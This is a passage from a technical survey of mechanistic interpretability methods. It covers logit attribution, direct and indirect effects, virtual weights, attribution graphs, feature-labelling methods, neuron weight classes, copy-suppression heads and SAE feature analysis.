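Baroni and colleagues tested this account by removing normalisation. They replaced the changing scale in each of GPT-2's normalisation steps with a constant, one step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The final models predicted text nearly as well as the originals, and direct logit attribution became exact, as the algebra implies it should.

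They then fixed the three strongest entropy neurons of GPT-2 Medium at their average activations. This changed the loss for all three neurons in the original model, but not in the model without normalisation, where the nearly empty token lists accurately described what the neurons did. Fine-tuning may account for part of the difference, because the neurons' effects also shrank in a control model that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned with its normalisation in place. But the effects disappeared only in the model without normalisation, where the scale could no longer change.

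The model without normalisation was also more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. We would expect this if neurons that limit its confidence had stopped working, but Baroni and colleagues think the increase in confidence is too large for that to be the only cause.

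## Following effects through later layers

Direct logit attribution measures what a component itself adds to a logit. Later layers also read the component's output, and their response can be larger than the direct contribution or have the opposite sign. Suppose that neuron A has an activation of 1 and raises the logit of "Dublin" by 2. It also excites neuron B in a later layer, and B lowers the same logit by 1.5:

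direct effect = 2

indirect effect = −1.5

total effect = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5

If we removed A and let the rest of the model respond, the logit would fall by only 0.5, a quarter of what A's token list suggests. If B lowered the logit by 2.5 instead, removing A would raise it.

We measure the direct effect by removing A's term from the final sum while keeping every later component's output as it was. We measure the indirect effect by keeping A's term but letting the later components respond as if A were absent. We measure the total effect by making both changes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models respond to ablation, shows that ordinary ablation measures the total effect, while direct logit attribution approximates the direct effect. The two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. In real networks, the direct and indirect effects need not add up exactly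 to the total, because later steps are nonlinear.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied Chinchilla, a large language model, as it answered multiple-choice questions. It compared the direct and total effects of the 45 attention heads and MLP layers with the largest direct effects on the correct answer. Their total effects tracked their direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which can happen when later components compensate for a missing one. A head in layer 24 had an unusually large total effect, most of which passed through later heads that promote the correct letter.

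A component's apparent function can also depend on which effect we measure. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines an attention head that continues ordered sequences, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday". This behaviour accounted for 33 per cent of the head's benefit to the model's predictions when measured by direct effect, far more than any other behaviour tested. It accounted for only 6 per cent when measured by indirect effect, less than copying (8 per cent) or choosing a number greater than an earlier one (11 per cent).

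### Connections between components

We can read from the weights how strongly A excites B. When A's activation rises by 1, A adds one more copy of its writing vector to the residual stream, so B's input rises by

connection from A to B = w_in(B) · w_out(A)

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this product a virtual weight. In our example the virtual weight is 3, and B lowers the "Dublin" logit by 0.5 for each unit of its activation, so the indirect effect is 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5.

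These products require no text, so we can compute them for every pair of components. But the same connection can have different effects in different texts. Suppose that B uses a ReLU and that other components also add to its input:

| Added to B's input by others | B's activation without A | B's activation with A | Indirect effect of A | Total effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
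| −2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A's activation and its connection to B are the same in every row, yet its total effect varies fourfold.

An attention head can also connect A to B by carrying A's output to a later position, where it becomes part of B's input. The strength of this connection is w_in(B) · W_O W_V w_out(A), multiplied by an attention weight that changes from text to text. A may also affect where heads attend, which none of these products capture.

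Interference remains a problem. If a model has more feature directions than dimensions, nearly every pair of features has a non-zero virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games. They also checked the connections of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest one in a million positive connections, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that text.

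To filter these out, they multiplied each virtual weight V by a measure of how active the source feature s is when the target feature t is active:

adjusted connection = V × average(a_s a_t) / average(a_t)

This adjustment gives zero for features that are never active together, and it made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. But it also hides important inhibitory connections, because if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together. Some tiny virtual weights also become large because their features often occur together, so the result depends heavily on the choice of text.

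Virtual weights were easier to interpret when Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features that were active on simple additions. Most of the weights between these features made sense. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" excited features that promote numbers ending in 5.

Interference can even harm a model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that learns which connections matter, and tests it on a toy model with a matrix of 128 by 128 virtual weights. Setting all but the highest-ranked weights to zero gave a lower loss than leaving the model intact. A toy model is small enough for this test, but a large model has far more connections.

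### Contributions from gradients

To include a component's direct and indirect effects in one number, we can multiply its activation a by the gradient of the output y:

contribution = a × ∂y/∂a

In our original example, the gradient for A is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so A's contribution is 0.5, the same as its total effect. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. Sharkey and colleagues report that such approximations work well in practice and are faster than replacing activations one at a time.

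The gradient describes only small changes, however. In the second row of the table, B is active when A is present, so the gradient is still 0.5, but A's total effect is 1.5. Integrated gradients, introduced earlier for input tokens, corrects the estimate. If we raise A's activation gradually from 0 to 1, B stays inactive for the first two-thirds of the way. The gradient is 2 over that stretch and 0.5 over the rest, so the contribution is

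2 × ⅔ + 0.5 × ⅓ = 1.5

When all the units in a layer change together, their contributions add up to the change in the output, provided that everything that reaches the output passes through that layer.

Melander and colleagues based a method called CODEC on these contributions. They ran ResNet-50 on 50,000 photographs and calculated how much each channel contributed to the score of the network's top answer. A channel is a group of units that apply the same detector at every position in the image. To calculate the contributions, they moved from a baseline image to each photograph in ten steps and summed each channel's contributions over all positions.

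Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer examined, with a few channels accounting for a larger share of the total contribution than of the total activity. The difference matters because a highly active channel can contribute negatively to the network's answer. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others, while channels in later layers were more likely to have mainly positive or mainly negative contributions.

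They next used a sparse autoencoder to group channels that tended to contribute together, and tested whether these groups were better targets for ablation than groups based on activations. Removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two groups most associated with "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on pictures of black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, groups based on contributions identified the important channels more reliably, so removing fewer channels was enough to destroy the network's ability to recognise a class.

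Contributions estimate the effect of removing a unit, so we should expect them to be better than activations for choosing which units to remove. The comparison is still useful because it shows how often selecting by activation picks the wrong ones. In the later layers of a vision transformer, removing the dimensions most associated with a class by activation harmed performance on other classes more than on that class. Melander and colleagues suggest that these dimensions may represent a class while suppressing it. Selecting by contribution worked better than selecting by activation there too, though less well than in ResNet-50.

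### Tracing the route

The contribution of 0.5 combines A's direct effect on the logit, an increase of 2, with its effect through B. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed, show these effects separately. Each node is an input token, an active feature or an output token, and each edge is one node's direct effect on another. Our example would have three edges: 3 from A to B, 2 from A to "Dublin" and −1.5 from B to "Dublin".

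The graphs describe a replacement model, in which features take the place of MLP neurons. The features come from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can replace the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active per token.

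They tested the replacement most directly on a smaller model with 18 layers. They chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. To study one prompt, they therefore make two changes:

1. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct.
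2. They fix all attention weights and normalisation scales at the values from the original run.

The output on that prompt now matches exactly, but only because the error nodes force it to, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of its incoming edges:

edge from s to t = a_s × w_st

where w_st adds up the virtual weight between the features and the corresponding products through attention heads. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential part of each graph, which typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

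People then have to label the features. Features near the input are usually easiest to describe by what activates them, such as the word "digital". Those near the output are easier to describe by the tokens they promote, so "say Austin" labels a group of features that raise the logit of "Austin". For features in the middle, people often have to consider activating examples, promoted tokens and connections to other features together. Researchers then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

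Labelling from examples alone led to mistakes even in arithmetic. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but Ameisen and colleagues initially thought it represented sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the text where it was active. They could establish what it responded to because they had its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Testing every possible input like this is impossible for a topic like refusal.

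### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In their attribution graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" excite features that promote the names of capitals. Both routes lead to the "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also excite the "say Austin" features directly, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

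To check the graph, the researchers intervened in the original model, setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other states' capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

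They also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by using "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppression, since many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of California.

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the intervention holds MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. They also had to push features well below zero to get clear results. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

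### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts they explained only a small fraction of what the model did. Tracing effects is difficult partly because error nodes have no incoming edges and no interpretation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the model's refusal features.

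Fixing the attention weights also removes any explanation of why a head attended where it did. When given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature on the correct option but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. Graphs normally omit inactive features too, even when suppressing them was the important step. For example, features for a familiar name can suppress features that would otherwise make the model reply that it can't answer.

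The replacement may also compute its output through different steps from the original. On a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in layer 1. Its graph is easier to read but omits a later stage, seen in the separate-layer version, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. The simpler graph is misleading if the original model also has this stage.

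Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 across 20 prompts. When they disturbed the original model and the model underlying the graph in the same way, the changes one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects in the next few layers than for effects in distant ones.

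Other researchers can now repeat this work with a public library for making such graphs, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a separate library for training cross-layer transcoders. For GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, its graphs had a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning about four-fifths of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. The score measures how complete a graph is and does not show whether the original model works as the graph suggests.

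Researchers have also applied the method to models that process images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4B with a separate transcoder for each layer. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that transcoders could replace the late MLP layers of a vision transformer with little loss, but performance fell when they replaced every layer at every position.

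### Describing features by their connections

Attribution graphs still require people to label features, often from their activations. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses connections to produce the labels. Its WeightLens method works without a body of text or a language model to write the descriptions. It collects tokens whose embeddings strongly match a transcoder feature's reading vector, along with tokens associated with earlier features that have unusually strong connections to that feature. It then runs the model on each token alone and keeps those that activate the feature. The description can also include tokens that the feature promotes.

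The connections to earlier features and the check that candidate tokens activate the feature are both important. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "all", but the tokens that best match its reading vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. One of its strongest connections is to a feature in layer 18 whose best matches are "All", "all" and "ALL", so WeightLens can find the right word through the earlier feature.

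The check can also reject good candidates. For example, a feature in layer 3 activates in code that draws graphs, and it has a strong connection from a feature for words such as "plots". But "plots" alone does not activate it, so WeightLens keeps only "receptor", an unrelated word that does activate it. Because many features depend on context, WeightLens found usable tokens for only 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B.

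Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed CircuitLens to describe features that depend on context. It calculates which earlier tokens contributed to an activation through attention heads, and hides the rest of the text. It also has the model continue the text and identifies which new tokens the feature helped to produce. CircuitLens then groups texts in which the same earlier features and heads activated the feature. A language model describes each group and then combines the descriptions.

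A feature in layer 21 is easier to describe when the description includes its output. It activates on the word "on" and certain verbs, a pattern that would be hard to summarise, but it mainly helps produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared both methods with descriptions that a language model wrote from strongly activating examples alone. Clarity measures whether text written to fit a description activates the feature more than ordinary text does. Purity measures whether the feature activates only on text that fits. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output. These are averages over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B, and the two comparisons used different sets of features:

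| Comparison | Descriptions | Clarity | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| First | Strong examples alone | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Second | CircuitLens, same 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Second | CircuitLens, 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Second | Strong examples alone | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

WeightLens named tokens that reliably activated the features but often missed other inputs that also activated them, which explains its lower purity. CircuitLens gave much clearer descriptions than the older method when both used the same text. With about a hundredth as much text, it matched that method's clarity but not its purity. The extra analysis also takes a lot of compute. Studying 1,000 features took about 8 hours on one GPU, and following their effects over 15 new tokens added about 12 more.

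Faithfulness was close to zero for every method, even CircuitLens, which includes a feature's effects in its descriptions. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think the model is too redundant for a single transcoder feature to change the output much, and suggest testing groups of features instead. If they are right, the low scores are little help in judging which descriptions of effects are accurate. So far, using connections has measurably improved only descriptions of what activates a feature.

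## Comparing what a component reads with what it writes

A neuron's reading and writing vectors have the same number of entries, so we can compare them. The cosine between them shows whether the neuron adds more of the direction it responds to, removes that direction, or adds something else. Gerstner and Schütze calculated this cosine for every MLP neuron in 12 language models. The calculation took less than a minute per model because it doesn't require running the model on any text.

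Suppose one direction in the residual stream represents "review" as the likely next token, and a simple neuron with one reading vector responds to that direction. If the neuron's writing vector points the same way (cosine near 1), the neuron makes "review" more likely, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If it points the opposite way (cosine near −1), the neuron makes "review" less likely, which they call depletion. If the cosine is near 0, the neuron responds to "review" but changes something else.

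### Six classes of gated neurons

A gated neuron has two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, and adds Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out to the residual stream. The function Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative, but it dips slightly below zero in between.

Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the contribution unchanged, since the two minus signs cancel. It does reverse the sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out, so that sign has no meaning by itself. Gerstner and Schütze therefore classify neurons by the size of this cosine and by both the size and the sign of the cosine between w_in and w_out. They treat anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly zero:

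| Cosine of w_in and w_out | w_gate and w_out aligned or opposed | w_gate and w_out roughly perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

To see how three of these classes behave, let r be the "review" direction and v a perpendicular direction that represents the expectation of a verb, both of length one. In the enrichment neuron, all three vectors equal r. The depletion neuron is the same except that its writing vector is −r. The conditional enrichment neuron reads and writes r but has v as its gate vector. This is how much of r each neuron adds:

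| Amount of r in the stream | Amount of v in the stream | Enrichment | Depletion | Conditional enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.73 | −0.73 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | −0.73 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.73 | −0.73 | −0.27 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −1.76 |

The conditional neuron strengthens the stream's existing evidence for or against "review" when a verb is expected. If a verb is mildly unexpected, as in the third row, Swish is slightly negative and the neuron weakens "review" instead. The last row shows a similar reversal for the other two neurons. When the stream contains evidence against "review", the enrichment neuron adds a little of "review" and the depletion neuron removes a little more. The class names therefore describe what a neuron does when its gate is clearly positive.

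A proportional change neuron would use r as both its gate vector and its writing vector, and v as its other reading vector. When "review" is likely, the neuron would make it more likely if a verb is expected and less likely if not. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that matches neither of its reading vectors.

Real neurons fit these categories less neatly. OLMo-7B has an enrichment neuron for "review" in layer 28, and its three cosines are between 0.50 and 0.71. It activates most strongly just before a review, such as on the line break after an e-book's description. Across the models, the cosine between w_in and w_out is rarely close to 1, so most enrichment neurons add something related to what they read rather than an exact copy. A neuron that reads "Ireland" and adds "Dublin" could therefore count as an enrichment neuron.

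### The pattern across layers

The 12 models come from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons write in a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80 per cent of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The few in late layers are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

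The shares for OLMo-7B, calculated from Gerstner and Schütze's counts of its 352,256 neurons, show how uneven the classes are:

| Class | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 0.1% |

Over half of the neurons fall into the orthogonal class, but this share depends on the threshold. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of OLMo-7B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. A neuron with a cosine of 0.3 counts as orthogonal here, although its cosine is far larger than random vectors would typically give. Gerstner and Schütze found that many neurons in this class cluster around cosines clearly above or below zero, and suggest that these neurons also strengthen or weaken what they read to some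 extent.

Gerstner and Schütze propose that the enrichment neurons add facts about whatever the text mentions, which other researchers have identified as an early step in recalling facts. The depletion neurons might then remove information the model no longer needs to predict the next token. Both ideas fit the layers where the neurons occur, but Gerstner and Schütze had not yet tested them by ablation. The pattern may also be specific to gated models, since in GPT-2, which has ungated neurons, depletion neurons appear mostly in the earlier layers.

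Conditional enrichment may be so common because it lets a neuron test for the same concept twice. For example, the reading vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but a concept along (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with both. If a neuron used (1, 0) for both reading vectors, half of all directions would activate it positively through an open gate. With (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other, only a quarter would, and the concept lies in the middle of that quarter. One neuron in OLMo-7B seems to test for "well" in this way, and its strongest activation in the sample was on "Oh", just before "well". A low cosine between two reading vectors therefore doesn't prove that they detect different concepts.

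A cosine also compares whole vectors, and each of a polysemantic neuron's vectors may mix several concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate these concepts. Their method, ROTATE, starts from one of the neuron's weight vectors and looks for a nearby direction that strongly affects only a few tokens, as measured by kurtosis. It then hides those tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. They call each direction a "vocabulary channel". A neuron has one set of channels for its gate vector and another for its writing vector.

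Avrahamy and colleagues tested the gate-side channels by having a language model describe each one and write 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. They counted a channel as faithful if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others did. Depending on the model and layer, 46 to 71 per cent of channels passed, compared with 33 to 49 per cent of comparable SAE features and 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline. The method finds channels from the weights alone, but the descriptions also drew on activating examples, so these figures don't measure how well the weights would do without any text. The researchers chose the tested layers because their weights line up well with the vocabulary.

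### How an attention head divides the work

An attention head separates reading from writing more sharply than a neuron does, because it has separate matrices for choosing where to attend and for computing what to add. With its query and key matrices, the score that position i gives to position j before the softmax is

score_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

where d is the number of dimensions in which the head works. If the head attends only to a token with embedding e_s, its value and output matrices change the logit of token t, ignoring normalisation, by

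change_t = u_t · W_O W_V e_s

A copying head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to, but another head can attend to the same positions and lower those logits.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that suppresses a predicted word if it has already appeared. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it is already in the text. At "and", the head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. Someone who saw only the attention pattern might reasonably conclude that the head was copying "love".

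They first examined the 5 per cent of predictions on which the head had the largest effect. These accounted for half of the head's total benefit, and 80 per cent of a sample of them fitted the description. They then used the weights to check the two sides of the head separately. They represented each token by its output from the first MLP layer instead of its raw embedding, because in GPT-2 small that output represents the token better for later layers.

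On the output side, 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary were among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most when it attended to them. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The prediction was reasonably accurate on real text. When the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2 per cent of the time.

McDougall and colleagues tested an attention head in GPT-2 by using a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a position where the model is predicting that token. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a head that matches identical tokens could also produce this result. But the match was much weaker when they used the token's input representation as the query, so the head seems to respond to what the model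 is about to predict.

To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, they kept only the part of its output that lowers the model's predictions of attended tokens, and only for the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They scored this with the same kind of ratio as in ablation scoring, so 100 per cent would mean that removing the rest left the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 that it changed them as much as replacing the head's direct effect with its average. The score was 76.9 per cent. Direct effects were the right thing to measure here because most of the head's benefit reached the output without passing through later components.

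This figure depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues compared absolute changes in loss instead, copy suppression explained only 45 per cent. Restricting output and attention separately also preserved over half of the effect of many other heads, so a score above 50 per cent is less distinctive than it sounds.

The weights explained what the head writes better than where it attends. The test behind the 76.9 per cent figure used the head's actual attention weights for the tokens it kept. When the researchers recalculated attention using only the part of each query that lies along the relevant unembedding vector, they recovered 25 per cent of the head's effect. Including related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitting two adjustments per token raised this to 61 per cent. Some other part of the query also matters, but the researchers don't know what it represents. They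 also don't explain when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

### Inferring what heads do from their parameters

McDougall and colleagues chose one head and studied it closely. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied the output-side calculation to every head in six models, with a method called MAPS. For each head, they calculate change_t for every pair of an input token s and an output token t. They then take a list of pairs that express a relation, such as France and Paris for "country to capital", and count how often the second token is among those the head raises most:

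relation score = (pairs in which t is near the top for s) / (all pairs)

"Near the top" usually means the top 10 tokens, or the top 25 for Llama-3.1 models because of their larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15 per cent, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. They also ran the test in reverse to find heads that suppress the second token. Of the heads that implemented any of their 20 relations, between 20 and 36 per cent implemented the suppressive version of at least one.

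The scores predicted what heads added to the residual stream on simple prompts such as "This is a document about England". These are some of the correlations for Llama-3.1-8B, first with the head attending only to the last token and then with its normal attention:

| Relation | Last token only | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
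| Word to compound | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Context did not change how well the weights predicted the head's behavior on capitals. On last letters, the weights predicted it much less well when the head could attend to other tokens, perhaps because the head was then doing something else.

Removing heads gave stronger evidence. Without the heads for "country to capital", Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals fell from 97 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on other relations hardly changed. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95 per cent. The heads that form comparatives such as "bigger" evidently do other things as well, because removing them lowered accuracy on comparatives from 91 to 20 per cent and on the control tasks from 92 to 63 per cent.

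With these lists, researchers can only find relations they thought to include. Elhelo and Geva therefore also gave GPT-4o the tokens that each head transforms most strongly and the tokens it maps them to. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, such as mapping "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". Its judgement of whether there was a pattern matched human judgement in 80 per cent of cases.

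MAPS leaves out the query and key matrices, so it shows what a head would do with a token but not when the head attends to it. It also misses operations that don't connect one token with another, such as those that depend on position. It finds less in early layers, perhaps because those layers don't yet represent information in terms of output tokens.

### The two sides of an SAE feature

SAE features have a reading vector r and a writing vector w, like simple neurons, and the two often differ. The average cosine between them is about 0.8 for a set of SAEs trained on Gemma-2-9B, and much lower for a set trained on Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features by multiplying these vectors by four of the model's own matrices:

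input tokens = W_E r

output tokens = W_U norm(w)

queries in the next layer = W_Q norm(w)

keys in the next layer = W_K norm(w)

Here W_E holds the token embeddings and W_U is the unembedding. The first product shows which tokens' embeddings match the reading vector, and the second shows which tokens the feature promotes. The third and fourth show how an active feature changes the query at its own position in the next layer, and how strongly later positions attend to that position. A feature can therefore affect attention even if neither of its token lists makes sense.

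Liu and Deng wanted to count the features that have a coherent list of tokens without having a person or a language model read every list. A list counted as coherent if its top ten tokens were spelled similarly and had similar embeddings, and if the scores of its top hundred tokens were concentrated on a few of them. For the output lists, they set the threshold for each of these three criteria at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and applied the same thresholds to every other layer.

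On average, 24 per cent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B met all three criteria for output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, 21 per cent met them for output tokens and 9 per cent for input tokens. The exact shares aren't very informative because they depend on the thresholds. For Gemma-2-9B, the share rose to 50 per cent when all three thresholds moved from the median to the more lenient quartile, and fell to 10 per cent at the stricter quartile. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's labels for the token lists largely matched the classification, but the test included only features that met all three criteria or none, which left out the harder cases.

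The pattern across layers is more reliable, because it barely changed when Liu and Deng moved the thresholds for output tokens. In both Gemma models, the share of features with coherent output tokens is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. The input lists show a similar U-shaped pattern. We would expect this, since Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and its SAEs' reading and writing vectors are closely aligned.

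In Llama-3.1, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the two halves of the U come from different lists. Coherent input lists are very common in the first layers and almost disappear after the first third of the model, while coherent output lists are almost absent at first and reach over 50 per cent of features in the last layer. Early features mostly recognise the current token, and late ones mostly predict the next. Someone who looked only at promoted tokens would find most of Llama's early features meaningless, although many of them have coherent input lists.

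To check that the output lists describe real effects, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 coherent features in each of 16 layers, eight per model. They measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token on the text that activated the feature most strongly. For comparison, they ablated a feature that had no coherent list but was active at the same position and had a writing vector of similar length. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the coherent features, depending on the layer, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs.

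Part of this gap comes from the test's design, which measured both removals on the coherent feature's own top token. There was no particular reason to expect the other feature to affect that token. But removing the coherent features also changed the prediction over the whole vocabulary far more, with a typical KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.38 against at most 0.005 for the other features. The results include only the size of each logit change, so they don't confirm that removing a feature lowered the logit of the token it was supposed to promote. The test also doesn't check the input lists, because ablation removes what a feature writes without changing what it reads.

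These effects are compatible with the near-zero faithfulness scores that Golimblevskaia and colleagues found for single features, because the two tests measure different things. A feature can noticeably change one token's logit at the position where the feature is most active without changing how often a concept appears in the text the model then generates.

For attention, Liu and Deng compared every feature's query with every feature's key. They call a feature a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, over 95 per cent of its attention would go to just ten features. In Gemma-2-9B, 54 per cent of features were query specialists, compared with 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. They call a feature a "key hub" if the ten queries that attend to it most would give it, on average, over a quarter of their attention. Key hubs made up 6 per cent of features in Gemma-2-9B and 1 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

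Ablation also supported this classification. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention more than removing a comparable feature did, with a typical ratio of at least 43 in each layer. For key hubs the ratio was between 9 and 37, although the absolute changes were small, averaging about 0.001 of a later position's attention. In Gemma, features without coherent output tokens tended to have stronger connections to attention, so some features whose token lists look meaningless may mainly direct attention.

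In the simulation, each feature competes for attention with all the others in the SAE (over 16,000 for Gemma and twice as many for Llama), whereas only a few hundred might be active in an actual text. This stricter competition probably contributes to Llama's low figures. The method also covers only the next layer, so it misses features that affect attention in later layers.

### How often each case arises

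We can work out from the weights what a component would do with a given input, but not how often the model produces such an input. This is especially a problem for gated neurons, whose behaviour depends on the signs of two products. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) therefore recorded the activations of every neuron in OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens and counted how often each of the four sign combinations occurred.

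One depletion neuron in the last layer has a writing vector that points towards "again" and two reading vectors that point roughly away from it. Because the reading vectors are similar, with a cosine of 0.72, Gerstner and Schütze expected the input's dot products with them to have the same sign most of the time, but on 67.7 per cent of tokens the gate product was positive and the other negative. The activation is then negative, so the neuron lowers the score for "again". In the strongest of these cases the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead", and the neuron may help the model avoid "again" there.

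The neuron was easiest to understand when both products were negative, which happened on 17.3 per cent of tokens. The strongest examples often came just before "again", for instance on "once" in "once again". Swish turns a negative input into a slightly negative output, and multiplying that by the other negative product gives a positive activation. The neuron therefore makes "again" more likely, although its weights put it in the depletion class. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) points out that researchers usually treat this negative range as inactive. Activations are larger when both products are positive, so a list of the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed these examples. The texts where both products were positive showed no obvious pattern.

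Two similar reading vectors can have dot products of opposite sign with the residual stream x if x has a large part that hardly varies. Suppose w_gate is (2, 1) and w_in is (2, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If the second entry of x is always 3 and the first varies between −1 and 1, then w_gate · x is always between 1 and 5, and w_in · x is always between −5 and −1. The two signs are always opposite, but the neuron's weights alone are not enough to predict this.

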